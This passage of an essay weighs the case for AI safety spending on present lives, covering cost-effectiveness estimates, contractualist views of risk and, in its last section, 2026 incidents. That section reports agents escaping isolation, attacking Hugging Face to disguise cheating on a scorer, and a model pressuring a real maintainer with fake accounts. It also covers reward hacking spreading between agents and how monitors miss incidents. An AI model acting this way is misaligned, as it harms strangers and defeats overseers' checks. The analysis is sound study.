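In 2023 Laura Duffy of the research organisation Rethink Priorities applied the donor's standard without counting the far future. She gave equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone after that. The period ends between the deaths of her future grandchildren and those of her great-great-grandchildren. This approach counts more people than a person-affecting view does, because it includes several generations not yet born.

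Duffy then described twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Each scenario sets the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the number of basis points of risk that success removes per $1 billion. In the most cautious scenario, the project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk, and a 45% chance of raising it if it does. Success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion, but after allowing for failure and harm, the expected reduction is only 0.2 basis points. Duffy considered three of the scenarios implausible. The other nine appear below, beside her estimates for malaria nets and for campaigns to free hens from cages.

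| Use of the money | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion (basis points) | Years of healthy life, or equivalent, per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most cautious scenarios | 0.2 to 0.3 | 13 to 47 |
| Three plausible but less cautious scenarios | 0.8 to 1.6 | 88 to 200 |
| Four possible but optimistic scenarios | 3.2 to 7.2 | 374 to 844 |
| Malaria nets | n/a | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | n/a | 73 |
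| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weights | n/a | 1,132 |

A project becomes ten times as good as malaria nets at about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy treated any smaller difference as a rough tie because the estimates are too imprecise for finer distinctions. By the same proportion, a project would match malaria nets at about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion, close to the worked example's thresholds for a donor who counts the living or the next century's births.

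Only the most cautious scenario does worse than nets on average. This result depends on assumed effectiveness figures, which Duffy drew from the range that people in the field find plausible. She also assumed that every project does more good than harm in expectation. Her study shows how effective a project must be, but not whether any AI safety project is that effective.

The comparison also depends on how much a donor cares about animals. Rethink Priorities' weights imply that a hen, if sentient, has on average about 29% of a human's capacity for welfare. At that weight, cage-free campaigns beat AI safety in every scenario except the implausible ones. At 1% to 4%, they fall between the cautious and the plausible scenarios. A donor who sets aside the far future but cares a good deal about animals may therefore have reason to stop funding AI safety. A donor who counts only existing individuals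 would have to discount most of the hens too, since farmed chickens live two years at most and the campaigns mainly help birds that have not yet hatched.

Duffy also considered donors who are averse to risk. If a donor dislikes having no effect and dislikes doing harm even more, a slight aversion is enough to make every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects that are 90% likely to help, if they have any effect, remain worthwhile, but most lose their tenfold lead over nets. Existential risk work fares better if the donor fears bad outcomes for the world more than wasted donations. The chance of backfiring matters in AI because some people argue that past safety research sped up the technology's development by making it easier to sell.

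### What a billion dollars buys

Other estimates for people alive now differ enormously. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland started from a figure published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which suggested that an extra $100 million a year might reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed thirty years of this spending, or $3 billion, and used Ord's 10% for the total risk. One per cent of 10% of 8 billion people is 8 million lives, at $375 each. He compared this with $4,500 a life for global health charities and a very rough $450 for the equivalent in animal welfare.

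Lifland did not conclude that AI safety is a donor's best choice. He thought the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and argued that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people.

His figure for existential risk work in general, $125 to $1,250 a life, drew a sharper objection. He had based it on a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each basis point of risk removed. A reader pointed out that this was a threshold for deciding what to fund, not evidence that any project meets it. The person who proposed the fund replied that the numbers could still be right, but traced much of the intuition behind them to "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking". The $375 for AI rests instead on a figure that was already several years old, and Lifland was unsure whether the 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage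 point.

Lewis (2018) reached a much less favourable estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's share of the risk by about 1%. Extinction would take some 247 billion years of life from the 7.6 billion people then alive, so the programme would save about 330,000 years in expectation. His model's average cost was $9,200 per year of life. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000, probably because averaging the cost across simulations gives great weight to those in which the spending achieves little. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to save as many years as possible. Even that is about 40 times the cost per year of life at GiveWell's charities, if a child saved for $5,000 lives another 70 years.

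Lewis called this a good buy but probably not the best one, since it compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes. A commenter replying to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimated a cost of $125 a life, assuming a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion would cut that risk by 1%. The table converts these assumptions to a common scale, in which the catastrophe would come soon and kill everyone now alive.

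| Assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion (basis points) | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, all extinction risks | 0.013 | about $100,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.1 | $12,500 |
| Needed to match malaria charities | 0.25 | $5,000 |
| Duffy's three plausible scenarios | 0.8 to 1.6 | $800 to $1,600 |
| Lifland, AI | 3.3 | $375 |
| Reply to Lewis, AI | 10 | $125 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 800. The last column counts the same people in every row, so the difference comes from guesses about the size of the risk and how far money reduces it, not from ethics. According to another reply to Lewis, work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller, more likely disasters, which might multiply its value by ten. This is more plausible for pandemic preparedness, which helps against ordinary outbreaks, than for research on controlling AI systems far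 more capable than people.

Better estimates may take a long time to arrive. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, and the replies offered a few rough models from 2021 and several reasons why there were so few. A grantmaker who had worked at GiveWell said that one of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field had existed. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy, which guides large donors, said that it does make such estimates, but another reply pointed out that big funders have little incentive to publish theirs. A donor who heavily discounts weak evidence will stay with malaria nets, whose effect has been measured in randomised trials.

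### The value of a career

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania applied this question to their own career, using inputs meant to persuade sceptics. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% fall in that risk each time cumulative research doubles, and counted only the 30% of the work that nobody else would have done in the same job. They also expected to work for only 3.6 years before AI could do the research itself. Even with these inputs, the student estimated that becoming a safety researcher would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

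The student's estimate that 90 billion people are at stake is much less conservative than the other inputs. It assumes 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out from other causes, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent. A 2% risk implies an expected fifty generations, or more than a thousand years. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive reduces the $5.1 million a year to about $450,000, and adding the next century's births brings it to about $1 million. Few graduates could donate either amount, so on these inputs the job is still better than giving for most people who are suited to it. But the margin is far smaller than at $5.1 million, and someone who might earn a fortune in business could reasonably choose differently.

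The 0.75% was also a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member replied that the group's published figure was 25%. Using 25% would raise the result roughly thirtyfold. The student corrected the record in May 2026 and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the exercise only as an illustration of what its assumptions imply.

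### More money and less time

Every figure above is an average or a guess about early spending, but a donor's gift adds to what others already give. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made this point in reply to Lifland. He thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk might be very cost-effective, but he expected tens of billions to follow over the coming decade​s, with returns perhaps 10 to 100 times lower. Removing one percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and save lives 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, while removing the next might cost over $100 billion and be at most about twice as cost-effective as those charities. Todd concluded that existential risk is a contender for top priority even if only present lives count, but that treating it as the clear top priority probably means valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one.

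Funding has since grown. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million from major funders in 2025 and up to $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The second total includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, set aside for catastrophic risks of every kind, and some grants are counted twice. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to annual spending, a rise from Shulman and Thornley's $100 million to these levels would increase Lifland's estimate of $375 per life saved to between about $2,100 and $6,900. The malaria charities' cost per life saved falls within that range.

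Much more funding could follow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the flotation price, and that one estimate puts new giving from leading AI firms' wealth at $37 billion or more a year. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the technology site TNW warns that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Some of the windfall will go to global health, so the cheapest opportunities to save lives there may run out as well. A donor has to compare the opportunities left in each field after other donors have given.

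Duffy's study did not model diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built a model that does. It compares whole funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including one for AI safety. The organisation is "highly skeptical" that any one cause is clearly superior, partly because extra money does less good in each cause as its funding grows.

Shorter timelines mostly strengthen the case for AI safety based on present lives. A catastrophe in five years would take about 35 of the 40 years that the average living person has left, while one late in the century would come after most people alive today had died. Lewis noted that a view limited to existing people is therefore especially sensitive to near-term risk. But research that needs ten years and money still invested in shares are useless if the danger arrives in five.

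AI timelines also affect the value of giving to the rival charities. The student discounted donations to GiveWell by about a quarter, mainly because advanced AI might soon end malaria and save the same children anyway. That discount looks too large, since a cure in 2033 wouldn't save a child who would have died in 2029. Bed nets last only about three years, as a reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* observed, so most of the deaths they prevent come before any such cure. But an early catastrophe would cut short the lives that nets had saved, so a donor who thinks one likely should count fewer years for each child.

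### Suspicious convergence

Some advocates say that AI safety is the best cause whether or not the far future matters. Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* gives reasons to distrust claims of this form. His example is a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and, on learning that his friend cares about human welfare, argues that it is best for that too. Even when two measures are correlated, the best option on one is seldom the best on the other. The fastest servers in tennis, for example, are not the best players. Reaching the extreme on one measure often involves sacrificing the other. Even when it doesn't, many options come close to the best on the first measure, and one of them will usually do better on the second by chance.

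It is less surprising for the same option to be best by both measures, value to the next few generations and value over the whole future, if there are few options, if the measures are closely related, or if a handful of options are far better than the rest. There is some reason to think the last two conditions hold for AI safety, because the same disaster would kill people alive today and prevent later generations from existing. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues on similar grounds that such agreement would not be surprising, but it doesn't try to show that the agreement occurs.

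Dropping the far future nonetheless changes the scores a lot. A project that prevents extinction loses more than 99.999% of its value if 10^16 future lives stop counting, while a malaria net loses almost none. AI safety can stay in first place only if it was already ahead on present lives, which requires the next $1 billion to reduce extinction risk by at least a quarter of a basis point. Early spending may well have done that, but it is much less clear whether the second or the twentieth billion does.

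Lewis suggests watching for beliefs that stay the same when a closely related belief changes. A donor who stops counting distant generations should expect to drop something, such as refuges that would let a few thousand people outlive everyone else. If every grant keeps its rank and budget, the donor has probably looked for new reasons to keep the old list.

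## What AI safety work do rights-based views support?

Government officials and donors both add up the lives at stake. On a rights-based view, a policy must instead be justifiable to each person affected. In AI safety, this supports tighter limits on companies that endanger the public, but it weakens the case for donors to fund very small reductions in risk.

### Complaints about risk

The best-known rights-based view is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People's objections, or "complaints", can only be about what happens to them, not about the world's total wellbeing. Contractualists also compare complaints individually instead of adding them together, so no number of headaches outweighs a death.

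It is less obvious how to weigh a complaint about a risk. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explains the options with cases devised by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. One will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg. The other places 40 million Californians under a giant roulette wheel, whose ball will fall and kill exactly one of them.

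Ex ante contractualists judge each complaint by the risk each person faces beforehand. Each Californian faces a 1 in 40 million risk of death, similar to the risks people take in crossing a road or cooking with gas. On this view, Bob's complaint is much stronger, so the government should use the wheel. Ex post contractualists judge complaints by the harm that results. Somebody in California will certainly die, and that person, whoever it turns out to be, has a stronger complaint than a man who loses a leg.

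If it is uncertain whether anyone will be harmed, ex post contractualists can discount the complaint. In another case, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is 63%, so the worst-off person's complaint counts for 63% of a death.

### Curran's argument against longtermism

The philosopher Emma Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she imagines a philanthropist who can fund either a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI security research. The research would halve the chance, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, that an AI disaster kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, it saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

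Curran concludes that a contractualist must save the patients. Ex ante, each patient has a complaint about near-certain death, while each citizen has a complaint about a 1 in 2 million risk. The ex post view gives the same answer because the citizens would all live or die together. They have 100 million complaints of death, but each is discounted by 99.99995% because death is so unlikely. Arthur could not tell the patients that he was letting them die to save 50 others, since in no outcome would 50 citizens die, and if he chose the citizens he would almost certainly save nobody.

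The argument is compatible with the view that future people matter. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have some rights, as "expected persons". Curran can accept this, since she assumes for the sake of argument that future people can complain just as living people can. She thinks their complaints are weak because so little of what we do now predictably affects them.

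Arthur's example involves no far-future people, since the disaster would strike within the citizens' lifetimes. The argument therefore also counts against safety work meant only to protect the living, if it lowers each person's risk by very little. A $1 billion programme that cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 40,000 would match malaria charities in lives saved per dollar, but it would give each person only a weak claim. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, proposes that contractualist donors compare the strength of the claims they can satisfy per dollar, and suggests that nobody's claim to work on existential risk is likely to be strong. Malaria nets do better on the ex post view because each child's risk of dying is largely independent of the others', so a large distribution of nets will almost certainly save somebody.

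An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would reject ordinary disaster protection. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a nearby city. A government can either protect the city or pay for one patient's treatment. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but her reasoning favours treating the patient. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and suggests two ways out. First, a government can justify a whole programme of disaster projects, because projects in many places will together very probably save someone, even if each one alone probably will not. Second, some defences reliably work when a disaster comes. Earthquake-resistant buildings, for example, are more likely to save a life the longer they stand.

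Curran doubts that longtermists can use either defence, because making success likely would take an impractical number of tiny improvements. Some AI safety work is closer to the earthquake case. Securing a dangerous model against theft, for example, could reliably prevent a known kind of harm. It is harder to say the same of research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet.

Another reply is to relax the ban on adding complaints together, as some philosophers do when the smaller complaints are close enough in strength to the larger one. Curran borrows a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve: a burden is close enough if you may refuse to bear it to save someone else from the greater harm. A man who sees a child choking across a road must go and help even if there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him, so tiny risks fail the test. But if crossing carried a 5% chance of death,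 many people would excuse him for staying where he was. A programme that lowered everyone's risk by five percentage points might therefore take priority over the ten patients. Even on the most optimistic donor estimate, however, $1 billion would lower the risk by only a tenth of one percentage point.

Curran acknowledges that readers may blame contractualism rather than longtermism for these results. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently forbid letting a man die to spare a crowd some inconvenience while permitting work on catastrophic risks.

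### A developer skips a safeguard

Arthur is deciding whom to help. A company that releases a dangerous system creates the danger itself. Suppose that a developer gains $1 billion by skipping a safeguard, and that this adds to the risk of death for all 8 billion people. If the average person has 40 years left, the added risk looks like this:

| Added risk for each person | Average loss of life expectancy | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
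|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, in a disaster that kills everyone | 5 months | 80 million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion, in a disaster that kills everyone | 1.3 seconds | 8 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion, from separate accidents | 1.3 seconds | 8 | 99.97% |

At a 1% risk of death, the developer can't justify dropping the safeguard to the people it endangers. Keeping it would leave shareholders somewhat poorer and make customers wait longer for a product, but neither loss is comparable to that risk. The ex ante and ex post views agree here because everyone shares the same fate. Cost-benefit analysis supports the same conclusion, since at $14.2 million a life, the risk to Americans alone would cost $47 trillion.

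At 1 in a billion, each person's risk is one twenty-fifth of what each Californian faced under the roulette wheel. Nobody has a serious ex ante complaint, and the cost to Americans is about $4.7 million, far less than the developer's gain. The ex post view depends on how the deaths would happen. If the system caused separate accidents, such as through bad medical advice, at least one person would almost certainly die, and that person's complaint would count nearly as much as a certain death. If the same average risk came from a tiny chance of extinction, each complaint would count only a billionth as much as a certain death. An ex post contractualist is therefore stricter about eight likely deaths than about a remote chance of eight billion. Curran defends treating such cases differently because she cares about what we can reasonably expect to happen, not the mathematical average.

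The actual risk from AI probably lies between 1% and 1 in a billion. Assuming rapid progress, the expert panel's median forecast is a 1% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth, the average person's risk of dying in it would be 0.1%, which amounts to losing about two weeks of life expectancy. That is the risk from the whole industry, so a single release would add only part of it.

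However, judging each release separately can hide the total risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's statement that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model, because at a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

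### Why a right against risk can be stricter than cost-benefit analysis

Now suppose that skipping the safeguard adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of everyone dying, and that the company and its American customers gain $500 billion. The expected loss is 33,000 American lives, worth about $470 billion, so the release passes a cost-benefit test even if many of the people at risk own no shares and never use the product. Each of these people loses about a day and a half of life expectancy, worth $1,420 at the government's rate, and gets nothing in return.

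The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would reject this, at least as described. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. The AI developer could come closer to meeting this condition by sharing its gains with the people it puts at risk, which a cost-benefit test would not require as long as the gains were large enough to share.

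This right also settles a case in which comparing complaints gives the wrong answer. Suppose an early release would let doctors save one patient who would otherwise die. Contractualism compares complaints one against one, so her near-certain death would outweigh each other person's 1% risk, just as the ten patients outweighed the 100 million citizens. It would then favour a release that endangers everyone. To avoid this, a defender of rights has to say that exposing people to danger is worse than failing to rescue someone, so the patient has no claim to a cure that puts everyone else's life at risk.

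Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who believe in such duties cannot oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy, because building it only creates a possibility that others will die. This is a good objection to an absolute right against risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* also argues that society would be impossible if nobody could do anything, such as driving, that carries a small risk to others. It suggests that a right may lose its force below some level of probability. But the fact that ordinary driving is acceptable does not show that a 1% risk of killing everyone is. Deciding where to draw the line is harder. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right against risk but face "notorious puzzles" when they try to define it.

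### Consent, disclosure and control

Häggström compares AI companies with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers first, AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

AI developers could not realistically ask everyone for consent. Giving each person a veto would block every project that affects the whole public, but without vetoes some people bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström therefore looks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This protects people less than individual consent would, because a majority can still vote to endanger a minority. People outside the developer's country have no vote in its elections, although they would die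 in the same catastrophe.

Even so, the argument supports several kinds of safety work without any appeal to future generations:

- **Disclosure.** People cannot accept or refuse a risk that a company keeps secret, so developers should publish what they know about the dangers of their systems.
- **Independent testing.** Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers to show that a risk is small before release. A company that profits from the release should not be the only judge of whether it has done so.
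- **Liability.** People who suffer harm should be able to claim compensation from those who caused it.
- **Democratic control.** Elected bodies should be able to set limits on acceptable risk and stop a release that exceeds them.

Liability fits ex post contractualism better than ex ante contractualism. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. If everyone's risk was acceptable beforehand, it is unclear what the eventual victims can complain about. The ex post view takes the harm itself into account. On either view, liability isn't much use against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or be paid. Disclosure and testing matter more for the worst outcomes because they come before release.

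Governments may also have a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life in international human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. That right belongs to people who are now alive. They combine it with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. Their reading of the law is not settled, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

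### Why extinction would be wrong

If everyone died tomorrow, 8 billion people would lose their lives. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think those deaths are not the only bad thing about extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, often horribly and too early, but others will outlive them. Philosophers disagree about why it matters that others will.

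Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, gives the narrowest answer. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only they give a particular person grounds for complaint. On this view, a violent AI takeover would clearly be wrong, but if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered from the decision, it is hard to see who could complain. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, disagree, arguing that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist.

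In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler describes another loss that living people would suffer. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem to lose its point, and their lives would go worse because nobody would come after them. This gives people alive now a reason to care about humanity's survival, but it applies most clearly when they can see extinction coming, because a sudden catastrophe would leave no one to feel the loss.

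Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has "final" value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, as people may value a great work of art or a natural wonder. This value does not increase with the number of future people, so it does not support calculations based on 10^16 lives. But it does explain why the death of everyone might be much worse than the death of nearly everyone. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that views of this kind inevitably run into conflicts. One possible conflict is that, if humanity is valuable in itself, there might be a reason to keep it going even when most future lives would be miserable.

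Ord offers two further reasons in *The Precipice*. The first is that earlier generations built up knowledge and institutions and began projects too large for any one generation to finish, and we would fail them if we let it all end. The second is that humanity's neglect of great dangers is a kind of recklessness, a flaw in its character. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power has grown faster than its wisdom. The comparison is forceful partly because an adolescent has decades ahead.

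Frick's and Ord's reasons do not depend on how many people will live, but they lose much of their force if one entirely ignores what happens to humanity beyond the next few generations. The complaints of people who might die in an AI disaster would still apply in that case.

### Limits on safety measures

The same rights also limit what people may do to reduce the risk. Suppose a government could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion by reading everyone's private messages. For someone who counts 10^16 future lives, that is equivalent to saving 10 million lives in expectation. But each living person would gain only about one second of life expectancy and would certainly lose their privacy. On the ex ante view, their complaint about the surveillance is far stronger than anyone's complaint about not having it.

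Ex post contractualists would also reject the policy. Curran points out that their view effectively rules out measures against risks that are already tiny, because even eliminating such a risk barely changes the chance of harm. But they might accept some surveillance to prevent frequent attacks that would almost certainly kill someone.

Some loss of privacy might be reasonable if the danger were larger. For example, if monitoring lowered everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, each person would gain about five months of life expectancy. The government would still have to use the least intrusive method that worked and let courts and voters check its use. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share, which is a reason for caution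 about who makes such decisions.

Inspecting the few companies that train the most powerful models is much easier to defend, because it intrudes little on the general public and those companies are the ones creating the risk.

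## Which alignment and security work holds up without the far future?

AI safety budgets fund particular projects, though the calculations so far have mostly treated AI safety as a single purchase. Some of these projects now address failures that have already happened. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by running commands on their own) broke into strangers' computers, cheated on assignments and worked around restrictions.

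### What the agents did

The largest incident began in early July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third for the research group Redwood. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the way the instructions require, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then they could already generate the answers, but they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer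 worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical.

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. It had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

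Anthropic disclosed two more groups of cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder conduct, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a fee to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the milder cases had "minimal real-world impact".

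The direct harm measured so far was therefore small. If an average incident costs $10 million to investigate and repair, which is only a guess, Shulman and Thornley's AI budget, which averages $1 billion a year, would have to prevent a hundred incidents a year to pay for itself on these savings alone. Most of the known incidents happened during tests, often with safeguards switched off, so the testers could have avoided them by testing less or in better-sealed environments.

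Still, the known cases probably understate the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) predicts that later failures will do far more damage as models become more capable. That forecast is about the next few years and doesn't depend on how many people will live after that.

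### Eight kinds of work

Each kind of work in the table is worth doing on some scale for the sake of people alive now. The last column shows what still depends on the far future.

| Work | Harm it prevents now | Who bears that harm | What the far future would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making agents honest and obedient | Break-ins, deception, ignored restrictions | Customers and uninvolved strangers | Budget |
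| Detecting reward hacking | Work that passes its checks but fails in use | Customers | Very little |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Release of models that help criminals | The public | Direction |
| Monitoring | Attacks that nobody notices in time | Strangers and the developer | Budget |
| Interpretability | Little so far | Future users, mainly | Rank and budget |
| Protecting model weights | Stolen models that run without safeguards | The developer and the public | Budget |
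| Safeguards against misuse | Cyberattacks and outbreaks of disease | The public | Direction and budget |
| Hardening software | Intrusions and lost service | Website owners and users | Rank, which would fall |

### Obedience and cheating

A restriction is useful only if an agent obeys it when it gets in the way of the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how much it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking the maintainer. On long tasks, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and had the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation. With sixteen such additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added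 an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so a safety test made up only of questions would have missed the problem.

Hansson's right against risk applies most clearly to people like the maintainer, who had not agreed to the exercise and stood to gain nothing from it. Government cost-benefit analysis and the donor's comparison also count harm to strangers, but they give it little weight when the damage is slight. The far future mostly affects how reliable an agent has to be. A business might accept an agent that oversteps its limits in one task out of ten thousand, while a donor who counts 10^16 future lives would keep paying to lower that rate long after the business had stopped.

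Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule, compared with 94% of agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, while 2% of the others did.

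Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats then cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

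Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates in real companies may be much lower. Still, the case for this work depends on the far future about as little as any in AI safety, because people who pay for software want it to work.

### Tests, monitors and interpretability

Before release, developers and outside testers try to find out whether a model can, for example, break into well-defended networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The public benefits from these tests because its members would be the victims of such attacks. In 2026, however, the tests led to most of the known incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off to see the full range of what models could do. The incidents are a reason to run tests in closed environments, not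 to stop testing, because a criminal who removed a model's safeguards would not report the results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

Leaving out the far future might change what gets tested first. An official worried about this decade's crime would start with hacking and fraud, while someone worried about a permanent loss of human control would start with deception and sabotage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage of safety research in four models and found no confirmed cases. Such tests are harder to design than tests of ability because, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, the tester has to determine whether a model will misbehave, not just whether it can. People alive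 now have reason to want both kinds of test, since a takeover would harm them too, but they might spend more of the budget on tests for crime.

Monitoring means watching what agents do so that someone can stop or investigate suspicious actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors can also search old records. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

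A monitor can fail if it relies on an agent's account of its own actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one Mythos 5 incident because the model had wrongly reasoned that its target was simulated. In AISI's case, the first sign was unusual data traffic, which could be detected without relying on the model's reasoning.

Thorough monitoring is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on AI analysis in six days, and they still had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule that out. People whose systems an agent might attack have good reason to want some monitoring, but following up every faint suspicion is much harder to justify unless the worst outcomes carry enormous weight.

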